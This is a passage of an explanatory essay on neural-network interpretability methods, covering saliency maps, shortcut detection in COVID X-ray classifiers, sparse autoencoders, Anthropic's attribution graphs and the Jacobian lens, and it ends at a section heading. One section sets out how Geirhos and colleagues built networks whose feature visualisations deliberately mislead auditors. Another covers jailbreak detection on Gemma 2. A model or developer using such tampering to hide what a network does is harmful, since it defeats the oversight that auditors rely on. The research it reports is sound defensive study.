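The simplest saliency map shows the gradient. For each pixel, software calculates how fast the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. But an input can matter a great deal even when a small change to it makes no difference. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, who introduced integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), illustrated this with an example that later papers such as *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeat:

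f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A network's output might rise from 0 to 1 as its input x does, and then stay at 1 as x increases further. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a gradient map would give x no importance, although raising x from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, mention multiplying the gradient by the input as a way to deal with such flat regions. This doesn't help here, as *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

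Integrated gradients looks at more than one point. The user chooses a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and calculates the gradient along the way. The score for each input value is

(input − baseline) × (average gradient along the line)

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In practice, software estimates the average from samples. At x = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which also average 0.5.

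The scores for all the inputs add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline, so the choice of baseline matters. In the example, the score would be 0 from a baseline of 1, because f(1) is already 1, and 2 from a baseline of −1.

*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a guide for newcomers, gives two conditions that integrated gradients meets. Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the output also differs, that feature gets a nonzero score. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that always give the same outputs get the same scores, so reordering or rescaling a network's units won't change its saliency maps. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives an example where two other methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail this second condition.

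A method can meet these conditions and still give a score of 0 to an input that affects the output. Suppose the input to the "exclusive or" network is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Along the line between them, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each input has a gradient of 1 on the way up and −1 on the way down, so both scores are 0. Yet switching off either input would change the output from 0 to 1. The plain gradient does better here because it is −1 for both inputs at (1, 1).

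Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. Each set produces a grid of activations called a channel. Software calculates how the score for a class, such as "cat", would change with each activation in the last convolutional layer, and averages these gradients over each channel. The averages α₁, α₂ and so on serve as weights for the channels A₁, A₂ and so on:

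heatmap = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose one channel has an activation of 3 in the top left corner and a weight of 0.5, and another has an activation of 4 in the bottom right corner and a weight of −0.25. All their other activations are 0. The heatmap is then 1.5 in the top left and 0 everywhere else, because the max function replaces the bottom right value of −1 with 0.

Grad-CAM heatmaps look smooth because they are computed on a grid much coarser than the image. Integrated gradients tends to give grainy heatmaps. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) compares the two methods on a photograph of a fireboat. It notes that Grad-CAM violates sensitivity and that integrated gradients may miss features in the hidden layers.

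### Shortcuts in chest X-ray classifiers

In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) investigated whether such networks relied on signs of the disease. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021.

DeGrave told the magazine Physics World that researchers were publishing directions for making their models, but not the trained models. The team therefore had to build its own versions, and had internal access only to these replicas.

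The main training set followed the approach of the published work. Its positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays from scientific papers and websites, and its negative images came from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American institution. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as lettering style, therefore predicted the diagnosis.

The networks did well on new images from the same collections, but lost half their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The team measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, so "half" presumably refers to the part above 0.5. Allen School (2021), the team's university department, reported more loosely that accuracy fell by half. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on new images from their own sources and badly on those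 from other sources, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks had the same problem. It also remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so different standards for a positive case didn't seem to be the cause.

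To find out what the networks in the X-ray study relied on, the team made saliency maps with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. The baselines were COVID-negative images from the training set. Averaging also helps with the "exclusive or" example. With all four possible input pairs as baselines, each input's score at (1, 1) is −0.25 instead of 0.

The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they frequently highlighted arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The team then edited images to check whether these features affected the output. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image lowered the positive image's log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 (dividing the odds by about 280) and raised the negative image's by 13.85 (multiplying the odds by about a million).

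As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's odds by more. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These figures are for individual images, not averages.

The team also trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into realistic positive ones, and vice versa. These networks altered the side markers and image borders, but also the opacity of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of disease. The classifiers reliably put the altered images in the opposite class.

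The saliency maps were useful in this study because the team could compare them with other evidence. The drop in performance showed that there was a problem but not what caused it. The maps suggested possible causes, which the team tested with the edits. Testing on outside images alone could also have missed some shortcuts. Networks could predict a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images, so a classifier could use these as shortcuts at a new hospital too. Janizek also warned, in comments to the Allen School, that a system might seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems became clear only over many.

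Because the team studied replicas, it could not show exactly which shortcuts each published network used. DeGrave thought clinical use of such networks was rare or nonexistent. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found shortcuts based on sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was the source of DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish positive images, but their findings concerned markers and positioning, so the two results don't contradict each other.

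### Randomising the network

A saliency map can look convincing and reveal almost nothing about the network. Adebayo and colleagues compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing method that marks sharp changes in brightness. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to the edge detector's output, even though an edge detector doesn't use a network.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" introduced two tests of whether a map depends on what a network has learned. The parameter test replaces a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. The label test shuffles the labels of the training images, trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels, and compares its maps with those of a network that learned the true labels. A map that depends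 on what the network has learned should change in both tests.

Gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero as the calculation works back through the layers. In the parameter test, its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomised. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by the guided backpropagation map.

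Integrated gradients had a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird remained visible, but the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The outline remained because each score is the difference between a pixel and the baseline, multiplied by an average gradient. For a white digit on a black background with a black baseline, every background pixel scores 0 regardless of the network, so the digit's shape can show up even if the network has learned nothing.

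A method that fails is no use for finding faults in what a network has learned, though Adebayo and colleagues allow that its maps might still reveal something about the network's architecture. Passing proves much less, because even a program that turned the parameter file into a meaningless pattern of dots would pass both tests, since the pattern would change with the parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the parameter test to a new kind of map, and it therefore goes too far when it treats a pass as a sign that the network uses the highlighted regions.

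Whether a method fails can also depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing more than one object, and trained one network to identify a digit and another to identify a shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed this modified test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original result, because every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random parameters.

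Expected gradients, the method in the X-ray study, also multiplies by the difference between the input and a baseline, so some of the structure in its maps could come from the X-ray and not the network. The marker swaps avoid this problem because they measure the output directly.

### Fooling feature visualisation

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested feature visualisation in a similar spirit. They began by building a network that gives misleading pictures on purpose. It contains a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and a small added classifier E. The output of E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for the artificial images that occur during a feature-visualisation search. With k as a very large number, three more units work roughly like this:

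B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, B is 0 and A behaves like the feather unit. During the search, C is 0 and A behaves like the doughnut unit. Visualising A therefore produces a doughnut, although A responds only to feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues could make a whole layer's pictures show the wrong classes or any pattern they chose, such as the Mona Lisa. Manipulating every picture in the last layer of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet) lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, ResNet-50, they manipulated the pictures without a classifier by adding units that stay at zero for photographs but take over at the much higher activations that the search produces. All 512 units in one layer then gave nearly identical pictures, with no change in accuracy.

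So even an auditor with full internal access can't rely on feature visualisation if the developer may have tampered with the network. The experiment does not show that ordinary networks contain such circuits, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that this kind of deception may rarely be plausible.

They therefore also tested an unmanipulated Inception-V1. They ran the picture that the search produced for a class, such as cats, through the network and compared its activations in each layer with those for real photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class, and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers and rose in the last third.

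Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one visualisation method and the last-layer units of one network. As they acknowledge, some mismatch is to be expected in early layers, since an artificial picture may have different edges and textures from a photograph. But the mismatch continues into layers that seem to respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should resemble a photograph of one.

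They also give a mathematical reason for caution. Feature visualisation looks for the input that activates a unit most, but knowing where a function peaks reveals little about the rest of it. For example, between x = 0 and x = 1, both x and x¹⁰ rise from a minimum of 0 to a maximum of 1, but at x = 0.7 the first is 0.7 and the second is about 0.03. Someone who knew only the lowest and highest points couldn't tell whether 0.7 produces a strong response or almost none.

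Geirhos and colleagues prove that this problem affects neural networks in general. Without further knowledge of the function, no way of interpreting the two extremes is guaranteed to predict correctly even whether a new input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. If the function is known to be a straight line in one variable, a guarantee is possible because two points determine the line.

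The proof rules out any guarantee that the pictures are right, but it doesn't establish how often they are right in practice. Geirhos and colleagues still consider them useful for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They also recommend looking at real images that activate the unit, though they note that other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too.

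### Interactive systems

Since a single picture is weak evidence, it helps to be able to compare many inputs and several kinds of view. Visual-analytics systems are interactive programs for doing this. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, divide their users into people who build networks, people who use them, and non-experts. Most of the work in their survey concerned images. Choo and Liu describe systems from the same period, which fall roughly into these groups:

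| User | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Students and other newcomers | Learn how small networks work | TensorFlow Playground, ConvNetJS |
| Engineers training a network | Monitor training and find faults | TensorBoard, Visdom, DeepEyes |
| Specialists in image networks | Study what groups of units respond to | CNNVis |
| Specialists in text networks | Relate units to words and phrases | LSTMVis, RNNVis |

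In TensorFlow Playground, users change the number of layers and units in a small network and watch how each unit responds to simple data. TensorBoard plots the training error and the activations of chosen units. DeepEyes lets an engineer remove units that rarely activate. CNNVis groups related units and shows the images that activate them most, which can help explain why training failed. Choo and Liu found most of the teaching tools too limited for real applications. They also thought the basic engineering tools displayed low-level numbers without making a network's behaviour much easier to understand.

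LSTMVis is a tool for recurrent networks, which process a text one piece at a time. A user selects a phrase such as "a little prince" and sets a threshold. The system finds the hidden units whose activations exceed the threshold during that phrase and searches for other phrases that activate the same units. If the results are all noun phrases, the units may respond to noun phrases.

Today's large language models are mostly based on attention, which Choo and Liu listed among the designs that visual analytics had not yet been applied to. The same kind of search is possible in these models, but most of their units are polysemantic, so it would work better on feature directions if someone had already found them.

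## Tracing the computation inside a network

Feature visualisation suggests what a unit responds to, but not how the network uses that response. To claim a mechanism, researchers need to show that one part of the network affects another and that the output depends on that effect. They read properties out of the activations, change activations while the network is running, and follow the effects from layer to layer. This work, known as mechanistic interpretability, requires access to the network's internals.

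### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose the hospital's engineer wants to know whether the language model distinguishes emergencies from other messages. She collects messages that doctors have labelled, runs each one through the network, and records the activations a₁, a₂ and so on in one layer. She then trains weights v₁, v₂ and so on, and a constant c, so that

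score = v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + … + c

is positive for emergencies and negative for other messages. The network's own parameters don't change. If the probe also works on new messages, the layer contains information that separates the two groups.

A network may not use the information that a probe can read from its activations. Suppose the "exclusive or" network had a third hidden unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁), with an output weight of 0. A probe could read x₁ perfectly from h₃, even though h₃ would have no effect on the output. The probe's weights are fitted to the engineer's labels, and later layers may not combine the activations in the same way.

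A failed probe is also hard to interpret, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect. For example, the inputs x₁ and x₂ completely determine their "exclusive or", but no linear probe can predict it from a weighted sum of the two.

### Changing the activations

Researchers intervene on a network to test whether it uses a particular activation or feature. They run the network, change some activations partway through, let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with that of an unchanged run. They can set activations to zero, push them along a feature's direction, or replace them with the values from a run on a different input.

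In the "exclusive or" network, setting h₃ to 0 never changes the output, which confirms that h₃ is unused. For the input (1, 1), h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and the output is 0. Setting h₂ to 0 raises the output to 2, so the output depends on h₂. However, none of the four inputs normally produces h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, or an output of 2. Replacing both values with those from a run on (0, 1) gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and an output of 1, which is the correct answer for (0, 1).

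Interventions on large networks can also create a state that no real text would produce. Finding no effect can mislead too, because when either of two parts is enough to produce an output, removing one may change nothing. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues note in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) that mechanisms often work in parallel like this, so one can be important without being strictly necessary.

Researchers also have to decide what to change before they intervene. Single units are poor candidates in a language model because most of them are polysemantic. A probe can supply a direction to change instead, but only for a property that someone has thought of and labelled.

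### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find feature directions without labels. It converts one layer's activations, a, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

f = max(0, Ea + d)

â = Df + g

Here E, D, d and g are the autoencoder's parameters, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. In the basic version, training minimises

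‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty that keeps most feature strengths at zero, and λ sets its weight. Designers also have to limit the length of the columns of D, because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the feature strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate.

The earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart shows why the penalty is needed. The activations (1, 0) could come from feature 1 alone at strength 1, or from all three features at strengths 2, 1 and 1, because 2 × (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) + (−0.5, −0.87) is also (1, 0). Both sets of strengths rebuild the activations perfectly, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so training favours the explanation with one feature.

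The penalty also introduces an error. If the autoencoder gives feature 1 a strength of 0.95 instead of 1, the squared error is 0.0025 and the penalty is 0.095, for a total of 0.0975. This is less than the total of 0.1 at a strength of 1, so understating the feature gives the autoencoder a lower total.

After training, researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They can also use the feature's direction in an intervention.

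Accurately rebuilding a network's activations does not show that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data whose true features were known. According to the conference version, three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Researchers don't know the true features of real language models, so they need other evidence that the features an autoencoder finds matter.

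### Linking features across layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations in one layer, but not how the network computes the next layer's activations from them. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, published two papers on a method for linking features across layers. *Circuit Tracing* explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

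Claude 3.5 Haiku has attention layers and layers of ordinary units, which process the information at each piece of a text. The researchers replaced only the ordinary units. They trained a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Its training resembles that of a sparse autoencoder:

loss = (squared error in each layer's output, added up) + λ × (penalty on active features)

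A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations it receives, while a transcoder predicts the original units' output from their input, so it can replace them in the calculation. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active for each token.

The substitute is far from a perfect match for the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method on a small 18-layer language model. With the largest transcoder in place, the most likely next piece of text matched the original's for 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

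To study a prompt, the researchers correct the substitute. They run the original network, reuse its attention weights, and add back the part of each layer's output that the transcoder failed to rebuild. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original. The correction guarantees this match, so the match is not evidence that the original network reaches the output in the same way.

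With the attention weights fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is its activation multiplied by a connection weight. If a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a connection weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", it would contribute 2 to that feature's input. The later feature's total input is the sum of all these contributions.

Software draws these contributions as arrows in an attribution graph, then removes the features and arrows that have little influence on the output. With the usual settings, this leaves about a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. A typical graph still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so the researchers group related features by hand and draw a simpler diagram.

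### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups both activate features that promote "Austin".

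This graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original network:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives completions that are not capitals |
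| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers suppressed a group of features by setting its activations to a negative multiple of their usual values, which is stronger than setting them to zero. They found the California features by tracing the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas".

The California swap is the most convincing test because the two-step account predicts a specific new answer, Sacramento, and the model gave it. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the swap would have been unlikely to produce that answer.

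The other results need more careful interpretation because the intervention holds activations in some layers at chosen values, which guarantees that certain effects match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the best evidence. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that they usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and used the one with the largest effect. The tests support the claim that a representation of Texas comes between Dallas and Austin, but they don't confirm every arrow in the graph.

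Arora and colleagues found a similar two-step circuit in a model from another company, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. *ADAG* (2026), which automates the description of attribution graphs, cites their work.

Another of Lindsey and colleagues' cases is closer to the hospital's. They told the model about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain on the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea, and asked which other symptom to check for. Its most likely answer was "visual disturbances". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) interprets the graph as evidence that the model took a route resembling understanding rather than a superficial one, but notes that the graph reconstructs the model only approximately.

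### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure doesn't come from a fixed test. They chose their published examples from the successes, and even those show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention is one of the largest gaps. The graph uses the original attention weights but doesn't explain how the network computed them. For example, if a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model chose that word because it followed "Aunt" the first time.

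The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended has the same problem. The model correctly chose option B, and the graph traced its answer to features that respond to text following "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where this gap made the graphs "essentially useless".

The transcoder's errors can also hide the important steps. In one test, the model refused a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost everything in the graph at those words was error that the researchers couldn't interpret, so they couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

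The graph normally shows only active features, but sometimes an explanation depends on why a feature was inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin, revealed this mechanism.

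Even features that appear in the graph can be hard to label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. The transcoder had divided what a person would call one feature into several narrower ones. In a study of addition, they first thought one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They could correct this because they could check every pair of two-digit numbers, whereas it is impossible to check every message a hospital might receive.

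The researchers also made the same change in the original network and the corrected substitute, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph can therefore describe a mechanism roughly correctly and still poorly predict what a change will do much later in the network.

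Researchers have begun to automate some of the manual work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write variations on the original prompt that keep its structure but change the names. It applies this method to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model, using a public set of about 2.5 million transcoder features. ADAG groups features with similar inputs and effects and writes descriptions of them.

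Researchers have also studied how widely a circuit is used beyond the prompt where they found it. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) started with a model writing sentences of a given length and found a subcircuit that counts down to the end. A search that didn't specify a task in advance then found the same subcircuit in use across many other tasks. The subcircuit also used the same geometric representation of length and position as Claude 3.5 Haiku. Together, these results suggest that at least some circuits are not specific to one prompt or one model.

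### Are the features useful?

If researchers can't check features against a list of the true ones, they can test whether the features help with a task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this in a 2025 report on sparse autoencoders. They doubted that sparse autoencoders had found a network's true concepts, or that such concepts exist, but thought an imperfect explanation could still be valuable. A valuable explanation, they said, should already help people do something they couldn't easily do by simpler means.

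Their task was to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, another open-weight Google model. Some examples contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusals. Others were harmless requests about harmful text, such as a question about how many words the text had. The researchers trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and also tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that the training set didn't include.

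Ordinary linear probes on the model's activations were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained ordinary probes on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations. These did worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the original activations. The autoencoder seemed to have discarded information that was useful for the task, so the use of just 20 features was not the only problem.

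The features did help the team find faults in the data, where harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant details, such as whether they ended in brackets. But the team thought simpler methods would probably have found these faults too. It decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though not to abandon them.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, finding that simple alternatives did about as well as sparse autoencoders at detecting misleading correlations and poor-quality data. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that sparse autoencoders repeatedly looked promising at first but lost their advantage when compared with a strong alternative.

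Earlier studies reported successes, including removing bias from a classifier and preventing a model from producing a certain kind of code. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* objects that each of these studies examined a single example and that the comparisons with other methods varied in rigour.

Sam Marks, who had worked on the bias study, disputed what the DeepMind test showed. He argued that even if an autoencoder perfectly separated a network's activations into understandable features, a classifier limited to a few of them might not do better on unfamiliar data. He thought the negative result was better evidence about whether interpretable features help with classification than about whether sparse autoencoders find the right features.

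He also objected to counting the probe's success as a success for interpretability. Someone who uses a probe only to classify prompts doesn't need to understand the direction it has found.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the probing test was only part of the evidence. Several other practical tests had failed, and the few successes mostly seemed narrow or contrived. He would have accepted slightly worse results, but he thought such a large gap meant that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts, or that harmful intent was not a single concept in the model.

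Marks thinks interpretability has most to offer when people can't collect data that isolates the problem. In the bias study, a classifier of biographies relied on gender, and the researchers removed the gender-related features without needing examples labelled for gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than he had thought, but he doesn't think this undermines the general argument.

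It seems reasonable to judge methods by their usefulness, which depends on the task. If the hospital has thousands of labelled emergencies and wants to catch the next one, the DeepMind results suggest trying a linear probe first. If the engineer wants to know why one message scored 64, she can't learn that from a probe for emergencies, even one that is always right. The negative results don't show that an attribution graph would fail at this second task, but its record on other prompts gives no strong reason to expect it to succeed.

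### Networks that are sparse from the start

Researchers can also try to make the original network easier to read, so they don't need a substitute. One way is to train a sparse network, in which most weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections. OpenAI worked on this approach in 2025.

A sparse autoencoder has only a few active features for any one input, but the network under study can still have dense connections. A network with sparse weights lacks most of those connections, so a researcher looking for the cause of a unit's activity might have three inputs to check instead of three thousand. Sparse weights only partly address Søgaard's concern about size, since a network with few connections per unit can still have many units.

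Studying a sparse network directly would avoid transcoder error, because the researcher would be reading the network that produced the output. But the sparse network is a new network, so reading it would not explain a score from the dense model that the hospital already uses, unless someone showed that both models compute the score in the same way.

### Reading words from the middle of a network

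*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the "Jacobian lens", which converts the activations in a middle layer into a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model produce, immediately or later. The method needs neither labelled examples nor a sparse autoencoder.

For each layer, software calculates how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, at the current position and later ones. It averages the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. If U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final activations into word scores, then, leaving out a rescaling step:

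word scores = UJa

The averaging is meant to find words that an activation tends to promote across many contexts. It also makes the ranking only approximate for any particular sentence.

One of the test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" ranked highly in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

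In a test on 50 two-step factual prompts, this kind of swap changed the model's top answer to match the new intermediate word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The "ant" direction might already contain some of the answer "6". To check this, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate word with swaps of the answer. Swapping the intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This supports the idea that the model first represents the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs.

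Another experiment shows that a model may not use information that can be read from its layers. The researchers gave the model short passages in languages such as Spanish and set several tasks. The language's name appeared in the lens readings at similar rates across tasks. They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. It must have used other information about the language, so reading "Spanish" in a layer was not enough to show what controlled the output.

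A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the readings. The model broke lines at about the right length when it continued a text with regular line breaks, but no line lengths appeared in the readings. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line, and swapping them changed the answer.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared their method with probes. They built a probe direction for the unstated intermediate step in each of 90 two-step prompts, and split each direction into a part made from a few word directions and a remainder. The word-based part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the model's answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the relevant word readings fixed, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect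 also depended on those words. So a probe can find a real feature even though most of its direction contributes little to the answer.

The lens covers only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary, although the researchers tried some extensions. Its readings in roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the failed swaps leave some cases unexplained.

The paper compares these word representations to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. Anthropic says in its summary that the workspace plays no part in most of what the model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts. The paper takes no position on whether the model has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside account, says the results don't settle the question. *J-Space*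 also reproduces a small example on an open model.

### Which models, and which text

These are the largest models that the studies name for each method, apart from sparse autoencoders, where Korznikov and colleagues refer only to "frontier models":

| Method | Largest model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gurnee and colleagues |
| Sparse autoencoders | Frontier models, unnamed | Korznikov and colleagues |
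| Attribution graphs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Jacobian lens | Claude Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 for some analyses | Gurnee and colleagues |

Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are its small, medium and large lines. Researchers can use a method on a large model and still leave most of what the model does unexplained.

Outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiments because they don't have Claude's parameters. They can use similar methods on open-weight models, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for this. The hospital's engineer could therefore trace her own language model, but she might first have to train a transcoder for it. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this can be expensive.

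She would also need to know what text the network received. If the word filter deleted "chest" from the patient's message, the network received a message about an unspecified pain that was probably from the gym. A correct graph might run from "gym" to features for minor injuries and then to a low score, but it would not show the deletion, which happened before the network ran.

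## What a tool adds to the network, and why users cannot see it

A word filter that deletes "chest" is one of many parts that can change what goes into a network or comes out of it. In *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) define a "compound AI system" as one that handles a task with several interacting components, such as repeated calls to a model, a document search, or outside software. Their colleagues at the software company Databricks found that 60% of businesses' language-model applications retrieved documents and 30% chained several steps.

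Even a score a company reports for a model can depend on such components. Google reported 90.04% for its Gemini model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. For each question, Google's software collected 32 answers from Gemini and returned the most common one if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it used an answer the model gave without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4's score came from a single call per question, so the software around Gemini may account for some of the difference.

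Schiestle and Imbrie (2025), in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, draw the line between model and compound system at training. If a step combines or reformats data in a way that the model didn't learn in training, it belongs to the system. Moving a function from the system into the model can turn tool opacity into model opacity. For example, people first got language models to reason step by step by asking for it in the prompt, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do so unprompted. Anyone who can read a tool's prompt can see such an instruction, but nobody can look up the trained behavior in a file of parameters.

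### One message, step by step

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), sort the changes that components make into five types of transformation:

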